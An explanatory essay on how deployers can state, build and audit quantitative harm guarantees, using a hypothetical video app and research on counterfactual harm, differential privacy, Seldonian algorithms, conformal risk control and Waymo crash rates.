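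Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so a trial that compared average survival would find no difference. But Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have lived without treatment.

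*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default level of wellbeing. Under its definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if choosing it over some alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one. Its example of the default level is a waiter who receives no tip, which harms him in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

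Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), apply this approach to the two treatments, with survival as the default level. The table extends the comparison to other defaults, assuming that the two treatments work independently of each other:

| Default | Patients harmed by no treatment | By Treatment 1 | By Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
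| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| Survival (Beckers and colleagues) | 46% | 16% | 20% |

Treatment 1 is harmless in the first row, but it harms 16% of patients if they could have had Treatment 2. In the first three rows, the default action never harms anyone. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody counts as harming nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default should depend on the question. If guidelines require Treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the doctor's inaction should be compared with Treatment 1, and it counts as harm.

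A deployer can exploit this freedom, so a guarantee should name its comparison in advance and list the alternatives. Beckers and colleagues imagine an automated car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its driver, Bob. The car spared him a worse injury if its only other option was to do nothing, but it left him worse off if it could have alerted him and he could have steered clear. Similarly, a company that compares only its old and new recommenders leaves out the option of not recommending self-harm videos at all.

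The company might also argue that a teenager would have found the same videos on a rival app, so the recommender did no harm compared with what would have happened without it. Beckers and colleagues reject this kind of excuse. They hold that a heart attack harms the man it kills even if a cannonball was about to kill him anyway. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with a more elaborate version of their formula, but they think that Beckers and colleagues find harm too readily. In their counterexample, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, whom enemy snipers would have shot whatever the officer did. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer harmed him. A guarantee can avoid the dispute by counting every case the recommender produces, whatever rival apps would have done.

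Comparing options in pairs causes another problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three ways to manage tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

- With no treatment, one-sixth of patients get outcome 1 and the rest get outcome 4.
- With strong antibiotics, half get outcome 2 and half get outcome 5.
- With weak antibiotics, five-sixths get outcome 3 and the rest get outcome 6.

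At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. A company that approved each release because it helped at least as many people as it hurt could end up with a version worse for most people than the one it started with. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utility instead, which prevents these circular rankings. But if only survival counts, average utility can't distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2.

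An absolute limit also avoids circular reasoning, and it suits the self-harm videos because the company can count what its recommender shows without guessing what would have happened otherwise. For the boy, a better comparison is having no recommender, because the clip would then have reached only the poster's followers, so the recommender is responsible for the other views. The old system is a poor baseline for either group, since it may already be harmful. The best available alternative is a useful second check. If a design that the company could afford would lead 10 teenagers to self-harm videos instead of 100, the company should have to explain why it isn't using that design.

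### From averages to individuals

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows how to write a limit on harm as a formula. It studies software that narrows down the answers an expert can choose from. The software does harm when it leads an expert to answer wrongly in a case they would have got right alone. The deployer chooses a limit, α, and the method finds settings that keep average harm below it. At α = 0.01, the software can cause up to one such error per hundred answers on average, but all of those errors could affect patients with the same rare disease.

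Beckers and colleagues describe two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000, one at random and the other only within a poor minority. Most people would judge these policies very differently. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the share of people harmed within each subgroup, which would expose the difference. A limit for each person is stronger still, and differential privacy shows that such a limit can be mathematically exact.

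### Differential privacy as a guarantee for each person

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about anyone whose data went into it. *Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on choosing its main setting, gives the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be a procedure that uses some randomness to produce a result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

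Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

Suppose the video company asks teenagers whether they have ever hurt themselves. Each teenager's phone sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a teenager who has hurt themselves as from one who hasn't, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. The company can still estimate the true share of teenagers who have. If 30% of phones send "yes", that share is about (0.30 − 0.25)/0.5, or 10%.

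The guarantee holds for each teenager no matter what the others do, because the definition covers every possible set of other records. Even if all her classmates told a snooper their true answers, the snooper could learn no more about her from her phone's report.

The table shows what ε means for someone who starts out 10% sure that a particular teenager has hurt herself:

| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can change | Highest possible certainty afterwards |
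|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23% |
| 4 | 55 | 86% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 99.999% |

According to *To share or not to share* (2023), ε is typically between 0.1 and 10. Many systems also have a second setting, δ, which *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) describes as a margin of error.

### How a deployer can weaken it

A deployer can satisfy the definition and still protect people very little, most simply by choosing a large ε. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critique of the US Census Bureau, cites an ε of 39.91 for the 2020 census, which would allow the odds to change by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷. It also quotes Frank McSherry, who helped invent differential privacy, on Apple's use of an ε of 14: "Anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee." These factors are worst cases. *Bayesian and Frequentist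 Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that the actual change in the odds is often smaller, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that it will be.

A deployer can also protect a unit smaller than the person. If the video company protects each view with an ε of 0.1, a teenager who watches 50 self-harm videos has a total ε of up to 5, because the losses add up. This raises the largest factor from 1.11 to 148.

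Apple did something similar, and also renewed its allowance every day. In 2016, it announced that its devices would add noise to some data before sending it to the company. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, reverse-engineered the software to find the settings, which Apple had not published. Each item had an ε of only 1 or 2. But the system allowed up to 16 a day across four kinds of data, carried unused allowance forward and set no lifetime maximum, so the permitted total after 30 days was 480.

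Actual losses were lower. One of the four features didn't seem to work on Macs yet, so a Mac could lose at most 6 a day, compared with 14 for an iPhone. But a test version of the next iPhone software raised the daily allowance by at least 29. Tang and colleagues warned that Apple could weaken the guarantee like this without users' knowledge or consent.

*Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023) examined Apple's later settings, an ε of 4 for emojis and 8 for websites, which still limited the privacy loss for each daily submission instead of the total. At an ε of 8, the software has a less than 2% chance of flipping each bit of the coded data. The researchers simulated an attacker who collects one person's submissions and tries to work out which emoji skin tone that person prefers, or the political leaning of the news sites they read. With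 enough submissions, the attacker did much better than chance, especially against people with strong habits.

Apple says it removes identifiers and IP addresses after the data arrives, which would make it hard to link one person's submissions. But users have to trust Apple to do this, and adding noise on the device was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

Differential privacy also leaves out some harms, because it limits only the effect of one person's record. If a survey finds that pupils at one school hurt themselves unusually often, an insurer could raise premiums for all of them, including those who never answered. The definition may not fully cover the boy either, because his image is in other people's records. If 20 classmates post the clip and each account has an ε of 1, the bound for all 20 together is an ε of 20.

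Some experts want a standard label that would let outsiders read such guarantees. Those interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) agreed that the label should include ε, δ and other measures of privacy loss. Apple's case suggests adding the unit, the reset period and the lifetime total.

A guarantee about injury can't be as exact as differential privacy, where the deployer controls the noise and promises something only about its own software's output. No company controls what happens to a teenager after she closes the app. But the video company controls what its recommender shows, so it can cap that exposure for every person and use a separate statistical limit for cases the cap misses.

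### The limit and the probability of failure

Suppose the company promises that no more than 100 of its million teenagers will be led to self-harm videos each year, a stricter limit than its original 100 a month. If the system averages exactly 100 cases a year, it will exceed the limit by chance in about 47% of years. To reduce that probability to 5%, the company has to aim for an average of about 85 cases, or fewer if cases tend to come in clusters. Unless the guarantee also states a probability of failure, readers can't tell which average the company intends.

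Who should choose the 100 and the 5%? The deployer knows best what each extra precaution costs, but it gains from a loose limit and doesn't suffer the injuries. A regulator can bind all competitors at once, so a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. But a regulator may act slowly, and it often depends on data from the companies it regulates.

The people affected know how bad the harm is. When a limit applies to each person separately, each can set their own. Tang and colleagues wanted Apple's users to be able to adjust their own rate of privacy loss, and a teenager could lower her cap on self-harm videos to zero. A shared limit needs a collective decision, and users could vote to sacrifice the boy for their own convenience.

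Porter and colleagues propose a test that protects minorities better. They consider a system acceptable only if no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to use it. A group that bears risk must also receive some benefit, and a group that gains very little must receive compensation. If the deployer can't arrange this, it shouldn't deploy the system. Specialists then negotiate with the affected people, or with representatives those people trust, until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. An independent person attends so that the richest party doesn't dominate. If people can't give informed consent, a trustworthy regulator may give it for them.

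This is demanding, and the paper applies it only to its imagined taxis. The paper acknowledges that nobody has settled how to measure psychological harm or how much of it is tolerable. "Reasonably" is also open to dispute, since the company may call any costly objection unreasonable. Still, the boy could clearly object to a system that exposes him to humiliation and gives him nothing.

Three European laws already require some companies to consider affected people, but none lets those people set the limit. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company planning high-risk use of personal data must assess the impact and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. Those people can include the boy, because his face is personal data whether or not he has an account. The AI Act of 2024 includes a duty for some deployers of high-risk systems, such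 as public bodies and lenders, to list the groups their system is likely to affect and the harms each group may suffer. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to minors, but the video app is too small to be covered.

For the video app, a panel of teenagers, parents, clinicians and people who have appeared in unwanted clips could reasonably propose the limits, and a regulator could approve them. The company would provide cost figures but have no vote.

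### Assumptions, checker and remedy

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how other industries set out such assumptions in a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough. The argument has to specify the scope within which it holds. Critics warn that a poor safety case can create false confidence, so each assumption should come with a number that someone can check.

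Suppose that without a cap, the recommender would lead 400 teenagers a month to self-harm videos, or up to 4,800 different teenagers a year. If the app mistakes 5% of them for adults and doesn't apply the cap, 240 cases remain and the company breaks its limit of 100. To keep the total to 85, the app could mistake no more than 1.8% of them for adults, even if its software detected every self-harm video. It would be safer to apply the cap to everyone the app hasn't confirmed is an adult.

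The checker should be independent of the company and have access to its logs. The remedy should stop the harm, help those already harmed and cost the company more than it gained from the breach. Restoring the old recommender, as the company would after a fall in revenue, may do none of these.

### The video app's guarantee, rewritten

The company's original guarantee was that daily revenue would not fall more than 1%. Here is a replacement for teenage users and for children who appear in other people's clips:

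| Part | Teenage users | Children in other people's clips |
|---|---|---|
| Giver | The company | The company |
| Who benefits | Every teenager who uses the app | Everyone under 18 in a clip that someone else posted, with or without an account |
| Harm | The app keeps showing them self-harm videos they didn't look for | Strangers watch a clip of them that they never agreed to |
| Limit | Fewer than ten such videos in any 30 days; the cap may fail for at most 100 teenagers a year | At most 50 views by people who don't follow the posters, until a reviewer has approved the clip; no recommendations from one hour after an objection |
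| Baseline | None; the limit is absolute | No recommender |
| Quantifier | Each teenager, plus a yearly total | Each child, counting all copies of the clip together |
| Probability of failure | At most 5% a year of exceeding 100 cases | At most 1% for each clip |
| Assumptions | Software recognises nearly all self-harm videos; unconfirmed ages count as teenage | Software recognises children and copied clips; reviewers recognise humiliation |
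| Who sets the limit | The panel, with the regulator's approval | The same |
| Checker | An outside auditor who samples viewing logs | The same auditor, who also samples clips and files test objections |
| After a breach | Teenagers see only videos from reviewed accounts until the auditor approves a repair; the company pays for support | The company removes every copy and compensates the child |

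The guarantee for children in clips counts views of all copies together. Allowing 50 views for each copy would repeat Apple's mistake, since 20 copies could then get 1,000 views. Anyone can object on a child's behalf, including a parent or teacher without an account. The 50-view limit protects children who don't know that a clip exists. But nobody can count all the children the software misses, so the 1% is harder to verify than the limit for teenagers.

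The self-harm cap would barely affect revenue, since the videos it covers account for about two in every million views. Reviewing clips would cost more, and so would the remedy. If teenagers bring in a tenth of revenue and watch half as much while the auditor waits for a repair, revenue falls by 5%. The original guarantee would have required the company to end the remedy early, so the new one needs one more sentence: "The company will keep these promises even if its revenue falls by more than 1%."

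## Building a system that keeps the guarantee

The rewritten guarantee assumes that the video company's software recognises nearly all self-harm videos, so the company has to build software that does. Two kinds of method can help, both using a measure of harm in place of the usual business metric. A Seldonian algorithm releases a new system only if the data show, with high probability, that its harm is within a limit. Conformal risk control adjusts an existing system until its expected harm is within a limit.

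### Seldonian algorithms

An engineer who wants software to avoid a harm usually subtracts a penalty for it from the score that the software tries to maximise. If the penalty is too small, the software accepts the harm in exchange for a better score, and the right size is hard to know in advance. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, replace the penalty with a condition on the learning algorithm itself:

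Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the training data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the system the algorithm produces from that data. The function g is that system's harm minus the limit, so a positive value means too much harm. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that meets the condition Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

The probability reflects randomness in the data. If the company repeated the whole process with many fresh data sets, at most a share δ of them would lead it to release a system that breaks the limit. The number of people such a system may harm is a separate quantity and belongs inside g.

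A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts. In the paper's regression algorithms, the first part holds 20% and the second 80%.
2. It uses the first part to select one candidate, the system that it predicts will perform best among those likely to pass the safety test.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harm. This is the safety test.
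4. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the deployer can keep the old system.

The second part of the data must not influence the choice of candidate. Otherwise the algorithm could pick a system that looks safe only because it happens to suit the test data.

### A safety test by hand

Suppose the video company is building a filter to keep self-harm videos out of teenagers' recommendations. The filter should block as few harmless videos as possible, but it may miss at most 5% of self-harm videos, so g is the miss rate minus 0.05. The company sets δ to 0.05. At a 5% miss rate, a teenager who would have seen 50 self-harm videos in a month would see two or three on average, well below the cap of ten.

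Reviewers have labelled 10,000 self-harm videos. The company uses 2,000 of them, together with some harmless videos, to choose how sensitive the filter should be. It then runs the chosen filter on the other 8,000, and the filter misses 240, or 3%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the true rate that needs no assumption about how the misses are distributed, as long as the videos are independent draws. With m test videos,

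upper bound = observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) = 0.03 + √(3.00 / 16,000) ≈ 0.044

The bound is 4.4%, so the filter passes. It could have missed up to 290 videos and still passed. With 300 misses, the observed rate would be 3.75% and the bound 5.1%, so the algorithm would return "No Solution Found".

Each time the company adjusts a failed filter and tries again, a bad filter gets another chance to pass by luck. The company should set the number of attempts in advance and divide δ by that number. For 20 attempts, this widens the margin above the observed rate only from 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points.

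Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious bound because it allows for the worst possible distribution. A bound from Student's t-test, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve, would be 3.3% instead of 4.4%. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. In an invented example about job applicants, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 records to return a solution more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000.

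For rare harms, the choice of bound determines whether a test is feasible. Suppose the company wants to test its original limit directly, by counting the teenagers whom the recommender leads to self-harm videos. To confirm a rate below 1 in 10,000 using Hoeffding's inequality, it would need to test about 150 million teenagers, even if none were led to such videos. Using an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, it would need about 30,000 teenagers if there were no cases, or about 47,000 if there were one.

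### Predicting grades and adjusting insulin

Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The software used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade, from 0 to 4, over the first three semesters at university. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28 between the average errors. With the gap limited to 0.05 and δ set to 0.05, a quasi-Seldonian method reduced it to 0.03. A penalty could also work, but only at the right size. One penalty left the gap at 0.26, and one ten times as large cut it to 0.04.

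A second experiment concerned type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, the patient uses a calculator to work out how much insulin to inject. Too little leaves blood sugar high, while too much can make it low enough to cause a coma or death. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Their algorithm had to adjust two of the calculator's settings for one simulated adult without making low blood sugar more common than it was under a physician's initial range of settings.

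In 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an improvement after one month of data, and always did after about five months.

This guarantee can protect an individual patient because each patient supplies new data every day. But it is also a "no worse than now" guarantee. The physician's initial range included settings that frequently caused low blood sugar, and the constraint alone would let the average harm from that range continue. The algorithm also can't learn unless the settings vary from day to day, so a real patient would bear the risk of the experiment before getting any benefit.

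### Who chooses what counts as harm?

In the paper's scheme, the "user" chooses g and δ, and in practice this is the deployer. Thomas and colleagues use "user" to mean the person who applies the algorithm, such as a scientist or businessperson, not the student or patient. The project's website, Seldonian ML, describes an interface through which data scientists select the definition of safety or fairness.

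A deployer could define g as a fall in revenue, and the algorithm would protect revenue just as rigorously. Thomas and colleagues point out that some earlier methods for safely improving a policy are Seldonian algorithms in which undesirable behaviour is always defined as a drop in the main objective. They also say that their framework does not address harms the person applying it never considered. For the video app, the panel that proposes the guarantee's limits should therefore also propose g and δ, and the engineers should build the rest.

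### Limiting unwanted recommendations

Conformal risk control adds an adjustable filter to a working system. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) applies it to recommended videos. The harm measure, or loss, is the share of videos in a list of 20 that the user flags as unwanted. A model scores every video for each user, and the system removes those that score below a threshold, λ.

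To choose λ, the deployer takes n past cases that it did not use to train the model. For each possible threshold, it calculates R̂(λ), the average share of flagged videos. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The second term allows for the possibility that the next user flags everything. If the next case comes from the same source as the past ones, the expected share of unwanted videos is at most α. With 999 past cases and α at 1%, the average share among them must be no more than 0.90%. With 99 cases it must be zero, and with fewer the method can't promise 1% at all.

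Conformal risk control takes far less data than a Hoeffding test, whose margin for 999 cases would be 3.9 percentage points. But its guarantee is weaker. A Seldonian algorithm limits the chance that the true rate is above α, whereas conformal risk control limits the average rate over all the calibration samples the deployer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can leave the true rate above α.

Removing videos can raise the share of unwanted ones in a list, but the theorem requires a loss that never rises with the threshold. Suppose a list contains videos A, B, C and D, and the model gives its highest score to D, the only one the user doesn't want. Raising the threshold removes A, B and C first, so the unwanted share rises from 25% to 100%. It falls to zero only when the list is empty. De Toni and colleagues note that a general fix is to judge each threshold by the worst result at any stricter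 one, but the user may still end up with an empty list.

Their solution is to fill the gaps with videos that the user has already watched and not flagged. The list stays at full length, and as the threshold rises, old videos that the user tolerated replace new ones that the user might not want. In the example, the unwanted share stays at 25% until the threshold passes D's score, and then drops to zero. This works only if users don't flag the old videos the second time. Some do, so the system reuses only videos that the user watched for long enough the first time.

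De Toni and colleagues tested the method on a month of data from Kuaishou, covering 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and more than 3 million viewings. With four different scoring models, the share of unwanted videos stayed at or below the target, whether the system removed videos or replaced them. When the system reused old videos without checking how long users had watched them, it missed the target.

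The replacement rule could be dangerous for self-harm videos, because a distressed teenager who watches them to the end and never flags them would have a "safe" pool full of them. De Toni and colleagues found that flagged and unflagged videos had similar viewing patterns, so watching a video for a long time is poor evidence that it is harmless. They suggest curated lists as an alternative source of replacements, and a clinician-reviewed list would suit the video app better.

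### Extensions to chatbots and language models

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the Seldonian test to language models. They train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. They then train a chatbot to be helpful and release it only if an upper bound on its average harm score is below a threshold. In experiments with three small language models, the method had a high probability of producing a model that was safe according to this test.

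The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, not to what happens to the people who read the answers. The cost model learns from pairs of answers where a person has marked the more harmful one. These comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would fit them equally well, so a threshold of zero doesn't correspond to any fixed level of harm. A deployer would have to calibrate the scores against answers that clinicians had judged acceptable or unacceptable.

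Conformal methods are also spreading to chatbots. *Conf-Guard* (2026) ends a conversation early enough that, with a chosen probability, the chatbot has shown nothing unsafe. This guarantee holds if future attackers resemble those in the calibration data. Other methods split an answer into separate claims and delete the doubtful ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that deployers often use a language model to make the remaining text fluent, which can add new false claims.

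There is a limit to what any such filter can achieve. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers models that may decline to answer. If a model's average error rate is μ and the deployer wants at most α among the answers it gives, then

share of questions declined ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

A large model with a 24% error rate at picking out names in text has to decline at least 15.6% of inputs to get its error rate on the rest down to 10%, even if it declines only inputs it would have got completely wrong.

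GPT-5 failed 9% of OpenAI's hard suicide-related tests after its October 2025 update. By Kotte's formula, a chatbot with that failure rate would have to decline at least 8% of such conversations to reduce the failure rate among the rest to 1%. But declining can hurt someone in crisis. Both families treat the fallback as safe, whether it is an empty list, a refusal or the old system, so the deployer has to check that. Passing the conversation to a trained person would be a safer fallback here.

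### How a harm limit can fail

A system can stay within a limit on reports while still causing harm that users don't report. Of the Kuaishou users who flagged anything in the month, 60% flagged fewer than one video in a thousand, and De Toni and colleagues left out the 71% who never flagged anything. On Instagram, too, very few people who had a bad experience reported the content. A user who never flags has a measured risk of zero whatever the system shows them. If people flag only one unwanted video in 20, a list that meets a 1% limit on flags could be 20% unwanted. The few users who flag a lot also disproportionately influence the threshold that applies to everyone.

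This failure shows up in monitoring when the flag rate stays low while random surveys or reviewers find as much harm as before, or when the rate falls just after a redesign that makes the button harder to reach. The deployer can correct for it by having reviewers label a random sample of videos or by asking randomly chosen users what they saw.

Random sampling is difficult for rare content. Only about 20 in every million video views by teenagers on the app are of self-harm videos, so reviewers would have to check about 500 million views to find the 10,000 that the video company's test requires. They would instead have to search where such videos cluster, and the guarantee would cover only videos like the ones they found.

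The data can also change after calibration. Teenagers invent new code words, so a filter that missed 3% of self-harm videos in January may miss 15% in June. Conformal methods assume exchangeability, which means that the new case could have come anywhere in the sequence of past cases without changing the probabilities. Kotte moved language models from one data set to another in 16 combinations where the basic error rate was above the target. A fixed threshold and a continually adjusted one each broke the target in 14 of them. When the data changed gradually, however, continual adjustment reduced violations from 60% to 4%.

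Labelling a fresh sample every week would reveal drift, but a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise at least one false alarm in 93% of years. "Anytime-valid" monitors avoid this because their error rate holds however often the deployer checks. With full feedback on outcomes, Kotte's monitor certified none of the 16 combinations, which is correct when the target cannot be met. If the video company's monitor raises an alarm, the company should return to a stricter filter until it has recalibrated.

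A recommender also changes its own data, even if nothing else changes. Each new version shows different videos, so records from the old version no longer represent what users will see. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this using the deployer's knowledge of how often each version would choose each action. If the new recommender is three times as likely as the old one to show a certain video in a certain situation, each recorded harm from that choice counts three times. The method then limits how far the new version may depart from the old one, so that the expected harm stays within the deployer's limit.

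This corrects for what the system shows but not for how months of viewing change a teenager, because it assumes that the environment stays the same. Harmed users may also leave, which makes the next round of data look safer. A falling harm rate is therefore a warning sign if the group of vulnerable users is also shrinking. The company can survey people who have left and keep a small, randomly chosen group on an older version that it knows to be safe. Later Seldonian algorithms address related problems. Weber and colleagues (2022) constrain the delayed effects of decisions, and Giguere and colleagues (2022) allow for a change in the mix of groups between training and use.

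Both families usually limit an average. Suppose the video company's filter misses 5% of self-harm videos, and all the misses use the same slang. Most teenagers are then well protected, but the filter blocks nothing for those who follow that slang. If they make up 5% of the teenagers whom the recommender would otherwise lead to self-harm videos, the company breaks its yearly limit even though its filter passed the safety test. Mistaking the same share of at-risk teenagers for adults would also break the limit.

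Breaking the miss rate down by language, topic and age, or looking at the most exposed users instead of the mean, would reveal this problem. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate limits for the different parts of an AI agent's actions, so that many harmless details can't offset an error in a rare but dangerous one, such as the recipient of a payment. It still has to pool the rarest categories, because they have too little data for limits of their own. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for every kind of case are generally impossible with finite data.

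De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold for each user who supplies enough data. At a 1% limit, that would take at least 99 of a teenager's own lists, and she would have no personal protection until then. A hard cap on the number of recognised videos each person sees works from the first day.

Third parties are the hardest to protect, because an algorithm can limit only harms that someone has recorded. The boy in the clip appears in neither the calibration data nor the flags, and viewers who enjoy the clip won't flag it for him. The failure would show up in complaints from people without accounts or in reviewers' checks of clips that contain children, but not in any chart of user outcomes. The company can fix the data by sampling clips instead of users and recording whether each person shown has objected. It can then give this harm its own g and δ.

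### What the limits cost

The experiments measured the price of safety in different ways:

| Experiment | Limit | What the deployer gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues: grades | Gap of at most 0.05 between average errors for men and women | Slightly less accurate predictions overall |
| Thomas and colleagues: insulin | No increase in low blood sugar | One to five months' wait for an improvement |
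| De Toni and colleagues: removing videos | A chosen share of unwanted videos | Full-length lists, and much of the ranking quality under strict limits |
| De Toni and colleagues: replacing videos | The same | Less ranking quality than removal, but more repeats |
| Kotte: names in text, large model | Error rate of at most 10% | At least 15.6% of inputs unanswered |
| Prinster and colleagues: designing biological molecules | Moderate limit on unusable designs | Nothing; performance could improve because the system wasted fewer attempts |

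Some of these losses are small, but none is measured in money. De Toni and colleagues measured how well the lists matched users' recorded interests, not whether users left or revenue fell. A deployer that claims a harm limit would cost too much should A/B test the limit and publish the result.

How bad the filter's mistakes seem also depends on how the deployer counts them. Suppose the video company's filter blocks one in 1,000 harmless videos. Teenagers watch a billion videos a month, so the filter blocks a million harmless ones, along with about 19,000 self-harm videos. The average teenager loses only one harmless video a month, and the app can show another in its place. The same filter sounds unacceptable if the deployer instead counts more than 50 mistakes for each correct block.

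## Checking the guarantee from outside and enforcing it

So far, only the video company has checked whether its filter works. Its rewritten guarantee names an outside auditor, who must decide how many teenagers to examine before agreeing that the company has stayed within its limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose the auditor examines n randomly chosen teenagers and finds that the recommender led none of them to self-harm videos. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is π, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − π)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, takes as the upper limit the rate that would make this chance 5%:

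(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this shortcut the rule of three. Finding zero cases among 30,000 teenagers supports "fewer than 1 in 10,000" at 95% confidence, because at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample that large would contain at least one case 95% of the time.

The length of time the records cover matters as much as the number of people. The company's original limit was 1 in 10,000 teenagers a month, but the rewritten limit allows 100 cases a year among a million teenagers, or 1 in 10,000 a year. The auditor therefore needs a full year of viewing records for each of the 30,000 teenagers. With one month of records for each, the auditor would need about 360,000 teenagers.

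*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers behind any "zero events" claim looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the auditor's reviewers recognise only 60% of cases, finding none among 30,000 teenagers supports only "fewer than 1 in 6,000". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 3,000 of the teenagers speak Spanish, finding no cases among them supports only "fewer than 1 in 1,000" for Spanish speakers. The same review notes that regulators advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, which is also a reason not to rely on users' flags.

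A test that allows no cases will often fail good systems. If a system's true rate is half the limit, a sample of 30,000 teenagers will contain no cases only 22% of the time. To give such a system an 80% chance of passing, the auditor would have to examine about 195,000 teenagers and allow up to 12 cases.

### What an A/B test would miss

An A/B test needs even more people, because it has to estimate two rates and tell them apart. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the standard formula for a yes-or-no outcome:

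n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of people on each version, p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The other figures give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the old recommender leads 1 in 10,000 teenagers a month to self-harm videos, a one-month test needs these numbers:

| Rate under the new recommender | Teenagers needed on each version |
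|---|---|
| 4 in 10,000 | 44,000 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 785,000 |
| 1.1 in 10,000 | 16.5 million |

The app has a million teenage users, so a test can put at most 500,000 on each version. Even at that size, the smallest increase the test can reliably detect is about 64%. If a new recommender raised the number of cases from 100 to 150 a month, the test would miss the increase about four times in ten.

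An absolute limit is easier to check, since the auditor has to examine only one group.

### Waymo's injury crashes

When a harm leaves public records, outsiders can check how often it happens. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is an example. American companies that operate automated vehicles must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under a rule called the Standing General Order. Police record crashes by human drivers. Waymo also publishes its mileage, which the rule doesn't require.

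Waymo counts crashes in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside its car, no matter who was at fault. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
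|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury crash where one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

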